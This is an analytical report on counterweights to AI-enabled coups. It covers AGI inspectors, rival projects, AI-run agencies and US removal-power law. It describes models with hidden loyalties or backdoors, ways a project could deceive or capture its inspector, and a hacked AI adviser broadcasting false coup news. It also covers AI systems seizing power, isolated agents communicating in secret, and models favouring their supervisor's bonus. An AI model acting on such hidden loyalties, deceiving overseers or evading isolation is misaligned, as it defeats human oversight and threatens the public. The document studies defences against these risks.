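An inspector leaves the project's own chain of command intact. Anyone attempting a seizure has to capture the project and then deceive the inspector, capture the inspector too, or ignore its reports. If the inspector has the power to halt the project, it can stop the seizure itself. Otherwise, it depends on the legislature, court or official that receives its findings to act.

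Suppose the project and the inspector each have an independent 10 per cent chance of capture, and an uncaptured inspector detects and stops half of all attempted seizures. The chance of a successful seizure falls from 10 per cent to 5.5 per cent. Making the inspector impossible to capture would lower this only to 5 per cent, while raising the inspector's success rate from 50 to 90 per cent would lower it to 1.9 per cent. In this example, an inspector's skill and access matter much more than its independence, although an inspector that depended on the project might never get that access.

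Forethought wants auditors to investigate whether models have hidden objectives. They would need access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and a detailed history of changes to it. Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends and storing it in several safe places, so that later checks can reveal tampering. The fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that someone inserted during training, because the model would already have been altered when the fingerprint was taken.

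The project might also have much better AI than its inspector, which could let it hide things from the inspector. To address this, Forethought proposes sharing advanced AI research capabilities with auditors. This would make detection more likely, but it would also give the inspector some of a rival project's power and potential for abuse. Leaving the audit to the project's own AI systems would be worse, because those systems might have the hidden loyalties that the audit is meant to find.

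Hastings-Woodhouse proposes two specialised teams alongside the board. An internal audit team would check that the project followed its safety rules and look for weaknesses in them. A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not manage the risk, so that a wish to continue the project would not distort its estimates. A special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, could do the audit. Inspectors general already have legal authority to see agency records and demand information.

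Access alone may not be enough for an inspector. Hastings-Woodhouse compares two American nuclear bodies, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The safety board has access to the Energy Department's sites and can make recommendations, which the department must respond to but can reject, while the commission can make binding rules. An AGI inspector with only the safety board's powers could expose a seizure but would have to rely on someone else to stop it.

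*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a framework for checking institutional power over AI, recommends independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence, and decision-making authority for AI that expires unless someone renews it. In a national project, expiry could make a weak inspector more effective, because the inspector would only have to persuade officials not to sign a renewal, rather than persuade them to order a halt. This would fail if the project could keep running without permission.

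### One project or several

The choice between rivals and shared control is also part of a broader debate about whether the West should have one AGI project or several. In the 2024 note, Forethought guesses that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. A single project would eliminate competitors that have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI, so the rest of society would have weaker systems to defend itself with. It would probably work more closely with the government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

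A single project could still have strong internal checks. Forethought replies that these checks would be a matter of policy, whereas companies share their products and watch each other because they have to compete to survive. Policy is easier to reverse, especially for a project that has become very powerful. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on how to govern a dominant AI project, also says that having several projects could relieve much of the concern.

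This is a good argument for keeping several companies but a much weaker one for keeping several agencies. Agencies do not go out of business if they lose customers, and a government can merge two of them or cut one's budget. The existence of rival agencies would therefore depend on government policy. They might defend their separate status, as rival security forces do, but they would lack the commercial pressure that Forethought's argument relies on.

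The case for one project is mainly about safety. A single project would end the race among Western developers and could devote more resources to protecting its model weights from theft. It might also build a large enough lead over China to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Forethought thinks that regulation could reduce racing among several projects and that the government could help secure them, but it accepts that it may be wrong about both. Its conclusion also depends on how the risk from misaligned AI compares with the risk from concentrated power. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at under 10 per cent, which it notes is lower than many other estimates. Someone who put it at 50 per cent would have much more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for time.

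The 2026 proposal from Forethought takes the opposite view, also tentatively. It favours a single international project with at least a short-term monopoly, so that its developers could slow down when necessary, and relies on joint authorisation to prevent a dictatorship. Its main reservations are that such a project would be unusual and bureaucratic, and might still concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. The two papers disagree more about whether shared control can replace competition than about the danger.

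If a government does centralise AGI development, Forethought recommends a partnership with companies over nationalisation, and letting several organisations sell access to the systems the project trains. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project. Formal rules would forbid using it for personal or party gain, and senior officials would check one another. Most of these measures are forms of joint authorisation or inspection. Commercial access would preserve some competition, but the sellers would all depend on the same models.

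A mixed arrangement in the 2024 note has the same weakness. One central project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. This would keep the project out of most uses of AI, but it would still have the strongest model before anyone else, and a loyalty hidden in a model during pre-training might carry over to every company's version.

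The note also suggests keeping several projects and requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable system. Someone who captured one project would still need to get that approval, or evade the rule, to pull far ahead of the others. But a captured central body could hold back every project except the one it favoured.

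## Whether agencies equipped with AI would resist a seizure

De Bruin concluded that a counterweight force made up of people stops a coup mainly because its members expect to lose status, or worse, under the new rulers. If AI does most of an agency's work, few people there have anything to lose. Whether the agency resists then depends on those few people and on what its AI systems do when they receive conflicting orders.

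### What replaces the motive to resist

Under the inequality for a palace guard, a force resists if p × V + (1 − p) × L − C is greater than A, where V, L and A are what its members can expect if they win, lose or stand aside. An AI system has no pension and no fear of prison, so in an AI-run agency these terms describe only the director and any remaining human staff.

This makes resistance easier in some ways. C, the toll of fighting, is lower if machines take the risks. When V is 100, L is 0 and A is 20, cutting C from 10 to 0 lowers the chance of victory the force needs to justify resisting from 30 to 20 per cent. The members of a human guard may also wait for each other to fight first, whereas a director could order thousands of AI systems to act at once.

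But plotters would need to win over or replace only the director, whereas the officers of a human guard might not follow their commander into a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that security forces keep a government tied to human values in two ways, and AI weakens both. One is discretion like the officers', which whole organisations can exercise as well as individual soldiers. The other is that a government cannot badly mistreat the people its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or let someone else do so.

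Kulveit and colleagues also explain that states would want AI staff because AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. But palace guards and militias become counterweights partly because they develop interests of their own, so a government that automated an agency to make it more obedient would remove part of what made it useful against a coup. This argument is theoretical, and it matters most if AI replaces nearly all staff, which no state's security forces have come close to doing.

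Training might substitute for the missing motive. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. Unlike the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed, a system that reliably did this would not switch to whichever side looked likely to win.

An agency can refuse to join a coup without resisting it. A guard that stays in its barracks does this, and the coup may succeed anyway. For an AI-run agency to resist, someone with lawful authority would have to order it to, or its systems would have to decide for themselves who the lawful government was. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear what AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, and that people may be reluctant to let autonomous weapons make such judgements. That reluctance would be reasonable, because a system willing to use force against suspected plotters could be wrong about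 them. Training therefore seems more likely to produce an agency that won't help a seizure than one that will fight it.

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) provides some evidence on whether AI favours its boss without being told to. The study asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut its spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The models' standing instructions all included an order to be objective, and differed only in two sentences saying whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

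Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when income was about to just miss the target than when it was about to clear it. For models that reported to the auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. These two increases do not differ significantly by the usual statistical standard, but the increase for models under the chief executive does differ significantly from that for models under the other two bosses combined. In a follow-up with four models, the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's own supervisor and 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

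Giving business advice is very different from defending a government, and none of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. Still, the experiment suggests that AI staff may take on some of their director's interests. That could help a counterweight whose director expected to lose their job after a coup, but the whole agency's motive to resist would then depend on one person's. Five of the eight models shifted clearly when they reported to the chief executive, and three did not. The effect therefore probably depends on how companies build a model, and a government could test for it before buying.

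### Three ways AI can defeat a counterweight

Forethought identifies three risk factors for AI-enabled coups: AI that is loyal to an institution's leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

Ordinary management decisions can create loyalty to a leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI project builds a system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits, but managers argue that these would harm productivity, so the finished system follows any legal instruction. If a manager then told it to build a secret loyalty into the next model, which may be legal, it would comply. A counterbalancing agency staffed by such systems would resist a seizure only if its director wanted it to. That may be enough when the threat comes from another agency, but if the director is one of the plotters, nobody inside the agency would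 refuse to take part.

Even a director who wants to resist may be unable to if the agency's AI systems have hidden loyalties, meaning that they appear to serve the agency but work for someone else. Such systems may fail or change sides when the order comes. Saddam Hussein needed a service of about 5,000 people to place agents throughout the Iraqi armed forces, whereas someone who tampered with a single model could have an agent in every office that used it. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely culprits, especially once AI does the research and few people see how new models are made. Researchers have already built models that conceal their aims until a particular moment. In 2025 Forethought judged this deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. The risk therefore depends on further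 progress in AI and on people leaving the development process.

If the plotters have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, a counterweight can lose its will to fight as well as its ability, because its chance of winning, p, falls. Suppose C is 10 again. A force with a 50 per cent chance of victory expects 40 from resisting and 20 from standing aside, so it resists. If the plotters' better AI cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the force expects 0 from resisting and still expects 20 from standing aside, so it stands aside.

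Exclusive access could also help plotters control what other officers believe. Forethought imagines a military in which most people rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A few officers with the most advanced cyber capabilities break into it and make it tell everyone at the same time that the coup has broad support and is already over. In Singh's account, plotters seize the radio station for the same purpose. Officers know that a broadcast may come from plotters, but this message would come from an adviser they consulted every day. Contradicting it might be one of the most valuable things a counterweight with its own AI adviser could do.

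The three risk factors also make each other worse. AI that openly obeys a project's leader can build hidden loyalties into later systems, and exclusive access makes those loyalties harder for anyone else to find. Systems with a hidden loyalty can also do their best work only for the person they serve, which gives that person exclusive access. A government that protected an agency against only one of the three risk factors could still lose control of it through another.

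### Agencies that share a model or a supplier

Two agencies with separate ministers, budgets and buildings can still run the same model. A hidden loyalty or security flaw in that model would affect both, so their formal separation would not protect against it.

The US Department of Defense recently depended on one AI supplier. In September 2026 its under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was worried that a single model might fall behind its competitors, but such dependence would also matter in a seizure. By then the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other companies. It was also giving three million military and civilian staff access to ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini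 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*). All three run on one platform, GenAI.mil, so whoever controlled the platform might be able to interfere with all of them.

The Pentagon changed suppliers because of a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department insisted that the software be available for "all lawful purposes". Forethought had counted terms of service among the safeguards that a government cannot change on its own. The Pentagon did not change the terms, but it could switch to another supplier. Having several suppliers limits the damage if someone captures one of them, but it also makes it easier for a government to drop a supplier that refuses a request.

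Models from different companies are also less independent than they look. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

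By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. With the same correlation, two agencies running one model would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent agencies. The effective number of forces, a measure coup researchers use, would be 2 for any two agencies of equal size, even if they ran the same model, because it depends only on personnel numbers.

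Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Any scheme that requires three of five agencies to agree would have the same weakness if all five relied on AI advice.

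*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Human experts' errors would be correlated too.

A government should do more than count suppliers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly the models behave and then checking whether that similarity predicts the kind of failure that matters.

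All of these studies measured unintentional errors, but the failure that matters most in a seizure is tampering. Two companies' models may get the same question wrong because they learned from much the same internet text. That shared text would not give one company's model a loyalty that the other company's director had secretly added to its own. Separate suppliers are therefore probably better protection against a disloyal director than these figures suggest. That protection would be weaker if one company's AI had helped to build the other's systems. Similarly, Forethought warns that if one project's AI designed most military systems in a hurry, those systems might share so much software that a few flaws would leave most of them vulnerable, whichever agency owned them.

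### A counterweight that falls behind

An agency with its own staff and its own model may still be too far behind the leading developer to resist a seizure. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the organisation that develops them, and that some may never leave it. If those systems speed up AI research, that organisation can extend its lead. Other agencies might not know this was happening, because they would see only the models that organisation chose to release.

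A delay of a few months also matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose the abilities of two projects, on some measure, double every six months, and one project is six months behind. The leader is then twice as capable. If research accelerates until abilities double every month, a six-month lag makes the leader 64 times as capable. No agreed unit of capability exists, so these figures only illustrate the pattern. If the pattern holds, a rival that was an adequate counterweight one year might be useless the next with the same six-month lag.

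*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the extreme case, a "snap coup", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system can subvert any political or military authority. An engineer might get that control through a backdoor, for example. If AI ever became that powerful, no weaker agency could resist it, but this is an assumption about future systems that nobody can test yet.

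One reply is that weaker forces have often stopped coups, as Boris Yeltsin's supporters did in Moscow in 1991. The parallel armies that Quinlivan studied did not have to be as strong as the regular army either.

This is a good reply as long as a seizer needs people. Yeltsin's side won because the plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey an order to attack. A director who still needed technicians, officials and soldiers could fail in the same way. Even a counterbalancing agency with an older model could help by keeping its communications working and telling those people that the outcome was still open. People with no AI might be able to enter a data centre and cut the power, if they acted before the seizer had copies of the AI running elsewhere. But if the seizer's forces were obedient machines, opponents would have no such doubts to exploit.

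Some forces in the historical cases were also smaller but had comparable weapons. Syria gave its new tanks first to the units around Damascus. An agency with fewer machines but the latest AI model would resemble those units, while one with many machines and an old model would be more like Iraq's huge but lightly armed Popular Army.

Speed is also a problem. Forethought expects that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day, so a committee that needed a day to decide whether to resist might act too late. Letting AI decide would save time but remove the people whose refusal the government was counting on. The reply therefore works quite well for a near-term seizure by someone who depends on human help, but badly for a later one by someone who doesn't.

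### Provocation and escalation

De Bruin found that coup attempts become more likely after a ruler creates a new militia or intelligence service, which gives some reason to worry about founding a rival AI agency. The rival would somewhat resemble both, since it would compete with the existing project for chips, researchers and influence, and might investigate it. The existing project's director might therefore attempt a seizure while the rival was still hiring.

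The director could respond with measures short of a coup. Forethought lists several ways for a leading project to protect its position, including buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging them. These seem more likely than an armed seizure, and they could leave a government with a rival agency that never catches up.

Forethought, by contrast, argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came along, and that safeguards could prevent that chance from arising. A counterweight deters a director who has merely noticed an opportunity, but it may provoke one who feels under threat, as the Ghanaian officers did in 1966. An American AI director would probably feel less threatened than those officers, since one who lost the post could find a well-paid job at a company. The United States also has strong norms against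 taking power by force. The risk of provocation is therefore probably smaller than in the states De Bruin studied, though nobody has measured it.

Resistance could also escalate, as it can between human forces. Two agencies with AI might attack each other's data centres and networks, and the damage could spread to civilian systems that use the same software or power supply. Machines do not get tired or frightened, so they might face fewer of the pressures that make soldiers stop fighting.

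The agencies would also have less time to settle their dispute. The Syrian standoff of 1984 lasted more than a month before the Asad brothers met and settled it. AI systems that responded to each other within seconds could turn a misunderstanding into a serious attack before either director had made a phone call. But a conflict between machines might kill fewer people, and a director could end it with one order if the systems still obeyed. It is unclear which effect would dominate.

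Counterbalancing could harm the public even if no seizure took place. De Bruin told Hamilton College that it can create incentives to repress civilians. Rival security agencies have to keep proving their worth to a ruler, and agencies with powerful AI might do so by watching citizens more closely.

### When the AI systems are the seizers

AI systems with goals their builders did not intend might attempt a seizure themselves. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) borrows the term "coup-proofing" for using AI systems to keep one another in check. The comparison with human forces is weakest here, because rivalry between two agencies gives their AI systems no reason to be rivals.

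Copies of one model may even resemble what Quinlivan called a community of trust. Saddam's tribe was too small to fill his army, but a model can have millions of copies, all with the same training. These copies might not cooperate, since copies with different instructions may work for different people, and So and Imas found that some models give different advice when their boss changes. But in August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another. Keeping agencies separate therefore does not guarantee that their AI systems will stay separate.

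If agencies use independently built models, their AIs should be less likely to all have the same unintended goals. Some risk would remain, because companies train their models in similar ways, which could produce similar faults. The correlated mistakes that Kim and colleagues found make this plausible, although a shared mistake on a test is quite different from a shared goal.

Human staff matter even more against a seizure by AI systems than against one by people, because everyone in both agencies would lose if AI systems took control, whichever agency the systems came from, and so would have a motive to resist. Rivalry between the agencies could weaken this defense. An agency that noticed something wrong with its own AI might keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, leaving the other agency without a warning.

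### Conditions for a working counterweight

A counterbalancing agency equipped with AI could plausibly resist a seizure if it had people who could refuse orders, an independently built model, and capabilities comparable to the main project's, and if the government created it before the stakes were high. Each of these conditions has drawbacks, and some conflict with each other.

To resist a seizure, an agency's human staff would need to hold posts it could not run without, and there would need to be too many of them for a director to replace quietly. Forethought wants employees to keep their influence over AI development even after AI could do their jobs. That would be hard to sustain. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states, lower costs and leaders' wish for control to push governments towards automation, so the posts would probably need legal protection. Governments would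 also have to accept that these staff would sometimes be slow or mistakenly refuse a lawful order.

Keeping an agency independent of the leading AI project can conflict with giving it comparable capability. The quickest way to help a weaker agency catch up is to give it the project's model, but any loyalty hidden in that model would come with it. An agency that builds everything itself avoids this risk but may fall behind. As a compromise, it could use the project's model for ordinary work and its own for advising its director and commanding its defences. This would reduce the conflict but not end it, because the agency's own model would still have to be good enough to do those tasks under attack.

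Forethought says that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. A counterweight agency has to start earlier, since it needs time to hire people, obtain chips and train a model. Founding it at the same time as the main project would also avoid taking power from anyone already in charge. If a government waited until the project's power alarmed it, the new agency would begin with weaker models than the project's and face a project director who already had a great deal to lose.

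## Agencies that all answer to the same president

A counterweight agency could have its own staff, its own model and comparable capabilities, and still take orders from the president. Rulers design counterbalancing to protect themselves, so it does little to stop a self-coup and may make one easier.

### How rival agencies could assist a self-coup

A president who wants to hold power unlawfully needs people to carry out the orders. In a November 2020 Hamilton College interview, *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, De Bruin argued that militias, street gangs and friendly local police could not keep a defeated president in office without the military's backing. If one professional army holds nearly all of the state's force, its refusal can therefore end the attempt, but a president with several capable agencies can give the same order to another if one refuses.

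An unlawful order that any one of five agencies could carry out alone would fail only if all five refused. If each agency had an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing, the order would fail about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), compared with half the time for a single agency. Under joint authorisation, where the order needs the consent of all five, it would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time. Rival projects, the arrangement closest to counterbalancing, would therefore give the least protection against a self-coup, at least if the agencies that refuse merely stand aside.

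Agencies that all answer to the same president might well stand aside if that president attempts a self-coup. De Bruin found that palace guards fight plotters mainly because they expect a new regime to demote them. A self-coup brings no new regime, so guards keep their positions if the ruler succeeds and may lose them if the ruler fails. Competition for the ruler's favour adds to the pressure to go along, since an agency can gain by reporting that another has doubts.

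### Divided forces and violence against civilians

Dividing the security forces can also put the public in more danger. Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that no design for internal security agencies protects an autocrat well against both rivals in the elite and mass unrest. A ruler who mainly fears rivals splits the work among competing agencies and recruits from a narrow group, while one who mainly fears unrest does better with a single agency that has informants throughout society. Rulers choose according to the threat that seems greatest when they take power.

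According to Greitens, fragmented and narrowly recruited forces tend to be more violent for two reasons. They are bad at collecting and analysing intelligence, so they struggle to identify the few people organising opposition, and they use force more widely instead. Their members also have professional and social incentives to escalate. For example, an agency competing for the ruler's attention might want to look tougher than the others.

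Chile's military regime tried both designs. From 1973 to 1977, a secret police agency, the army, the navy, the air force and the national police all did internal security work, and no authority coordinated them. After that, one agency took the lead. Violence was high in the regime's early years and fell later, but the reorganisation may explain only part of the fall, because by 1977 the regime had already killed, jailed or exiled many of its opponents.

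A single agency may kill fewer people partly because it watches the population more closely. By Greitens's figures, Saddam Hussein's fragmented services had one employee for every 5,090 Iraqis, while East Germany's Stasi had one officer for every 166 people. At the Stasi's ratio, the United States would need about two million officers. AI that could read messages and track movements might do much of their work, whether the government had one security agency or ten. Divided forces would then have better intelligence, which would remove one cause of their violence, but they would still have incentives to escalate.

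These findings come from autocracies, so applying them to the United States is a large inference. American agencies recruit widely and work under courts that can limit them. Greitens's work is therefore better evidence of how rival agencies might behave after a successful self-coup than of how they would behave in normal times.

### Who controls AI in Washington

Several parts of the federal government had some power over frontier AI by December 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order of the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare concluded that the government now had a licensing system in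 practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The intelligence agencies also have a role. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. It aims for the command to start work by October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November reported by DefenseScoop.

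Outside the government, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

None of these bodies is a counterweight to the president. A counterweight needs its own chain of command and interests, comparable weapons, and a position near whatever a plotter would have to seize. The Commerce Department comes closest to having a weapon, since it kept two leading models off the market for nearly three weeks. But the president can fire the commerce secretary, so the department could block a company's release on the president's orders but could hardly block one the president wanted.

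The Autonomous Warfare Command will have weapons, but its commander will answer to the same defence secretary as the army. It also centralises control, whereas Forethought suggests that many lower-ranking officers should each control a small group of autonomous weapons. Combining the drone programmes may make them work better, but it may also reduce the number of people who would have to agree before someone could misuse the drones.

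The task force could make the system even less divided. Greitens classifies a security apparatus partly by whether an authority coordinates its agencies. If Clayton's task force gains the power to coordinate the departments, American control of AI will look more like the unitary type. The auditors are the only outsiders. The companies they examine will hire them, and the commitment behind their work is voluntary. They resemble a separate inspector, but they cannot halt anything and have no mandate to inspect the government.

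This scattered authority is not counterbalancing. Dworschak's term "differentiation" fits it better, because the agencies have separate jobs and nobody designed them to resist one another. It would mostly just delay a president, but it offers some protection against lower officials. For example, a commerce secretary who tried to take control of frontier AI would have no drones, and a drone commander would have no power over model releases.

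### The power to remove agency heads

When Congress wanted to give an agency some independence from the president, it usually created a commission whose members served fixed terms, and let the president dismiss them only for misconduct or poor performance. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended this arrangement on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 without giving any of the reasons the law required. The court ruled six to three that her protection from dismissal was unconstitutional, and overruled the 1935 decision that had upheld such protection.

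The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises part of that power. Chief Justice John Roberts borrowed Alexander Hamilton's argument that people who share executive power can hide mistakes and blame one another. This is a serious objection to dividing an AGI project, because if five agencies shared control of it, voters might not know which one to hold responsible for a disaster. But the argument depends on voters being able to punish the president later, and a successful self-coup would prevent that.

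The court did not define the limits of executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) identifies three activities that the majority clearly counted as executive: making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases within an agency, and suing in federal court on the government's behalf. A commission that licensed AI models or ordered companies to stop training would do much the same things, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. Officials inside a state-run project would have an even weaker claim to protection from dismissal, especially if the project were military.

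On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. The three dissenting justices fairly asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule, but the majority's answer leaves little room for an AI exception.

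Inspectors face a similar problem. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested a special inspector general to audit the project, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in a single night. Congress could instead put the inspector in its own branch, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official whom Congress can remove. So an inspector whom the president could not fire could probably only investigate and report, not halt the project.

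The removal power also weakens joint authorisation. In the earlier example, five agencies that all had to consent would block an unlawful order about 97 per cent of the time. Now suppose the president can dismiss an agency head who refuses, and can try up to three people in each post, each with the same 50 per cent chance of refusing. The chance of finding a compliant head for one agency is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. The chance of finding one for all five is 0.875⁵, or about 51 per cent, so the agencies would block the order only about 49 per cent of the time. Real replacements would probably refuse less than half the time, because the president would choose people willing to comply.

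The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require Senate approval of nominees to an agency, a quorum for its votes, and a supermajority for its major decisions. It adds that such rules may keep the agency from acting quickly, or at all.

That paralysis could be useful in an AGI project. If the law required the votes of, say, four Senate-approved board members to deploy a new model, a president who dismissed the board would also block the deployment until the Senate approved replacements. Requiring the same votes to halt the project would be dangerous, because dismissing the board would then keep it running. A president might ignore either rule, but that would at least break a clear law, and judges and staff could recognise the violation.

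### Counterweights outside the executive

The American founders looked for counterweights mainly outside the executive. In *Federalist No. 46* (1788), James Madison considered what would happen if the federal government turned its army against the states. He reckoned that no country could keep a standing army larger than one per cent of its population, which for the United States meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. They would face state militias of nearly half a million men, or about 17 to 20 for every soldier, led by their own officers and by state governments they trusted.

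The militias met most of the conditions for a real counterweight, including separate command and comparable weapons. Their modern successor, the National Guard, has about 430,000 members, compared with about 1.3 million active-duty troops. The president can also call the Guard into federal service. AI could undo what remains of Madison's argument, which relied on the army's size being limited by the number of people a country could spare. An army of machines would be limited instead by money, chips and factories, and the federal government can outspend any state.

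Madison did not want the same rivalry inside the executive. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Slaughter*, he told the First Congress in 1789 that every officer should depend on the president, and the president on the community. On that view, dividing an AGI project among federal agencies puts the checks in the wrong place.

Congress has the strongest formal position. It could fund the project for one year at a time, so that funding would end unless both houses agreed to renew it. Congress would find it much harder to take back powers it had already granted, because the president could veto the bill and an override needs two thirds of each house. Justice Neil Gorsuch made this point about agencies in a separate opinion in *Slaughter*. Limits written into the law creating the project would therefore be far more useful than limits Congress hoped to add later. Even then, members of Congress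 would need help from people who understood the project and did not work for it.

States can regulate AI companies and take them to court, but they generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations. They would therefore have more influence over a project the government contracted out to companies than over one it ran itself.

### When a supplier refuses

AI companies have some advantages as counterweights, since they build the models and have their own staff, owners and commercial interests. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic over a contract dispute that tested how far a supplier can restrain the government.

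Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). Anthropic's terms for the Department of War always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the department asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

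On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats conflict, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

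Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the department would be relying on a black box under a hostile party's control. Michael later said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its restrictions.

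The government's general concern was reasonable, because a commander may not have time to wait for a company's permission and no voter chose the company's executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for AFPI, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Any effective counterweight would raise the same problem, because a body that can block an unlawful order can usually block a lawful one too.

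Two courts reached different results. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government, and had not given the company a fair hearing first. It also found that once the department had Claude, Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down the model, or see what officials did with it. The two restrictions were only promises in a contract. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

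On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 supply chain law (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. It concluded that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not the company's views on regulation, and that the president and the defence secretary had to balance the risks. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

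The factual findings are easier to reconcile than the outcomes, because a company may be unable to interfere with a model after delivery and still deliver one that refuses certain requests. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government also told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct actions under different laws.

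The appeals ruling could make it harder to prevent AI-enabled coups by having developers train models to refuse to help with them, as Forethought proposes. Under the majority's reasoning, officials buying a model might be able to call such built-in restrictions a security risk, because they may stop the model from doing what the officials ask, and exclude the supplier. A refusal that covered only clearly illegal acts would be easier to defend than Anthropic's terms, which also ruled out some lawful ones. But the officials who judged the risk would work for the president whose orders the model might refuse. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring the same refusals in every model the government buys.

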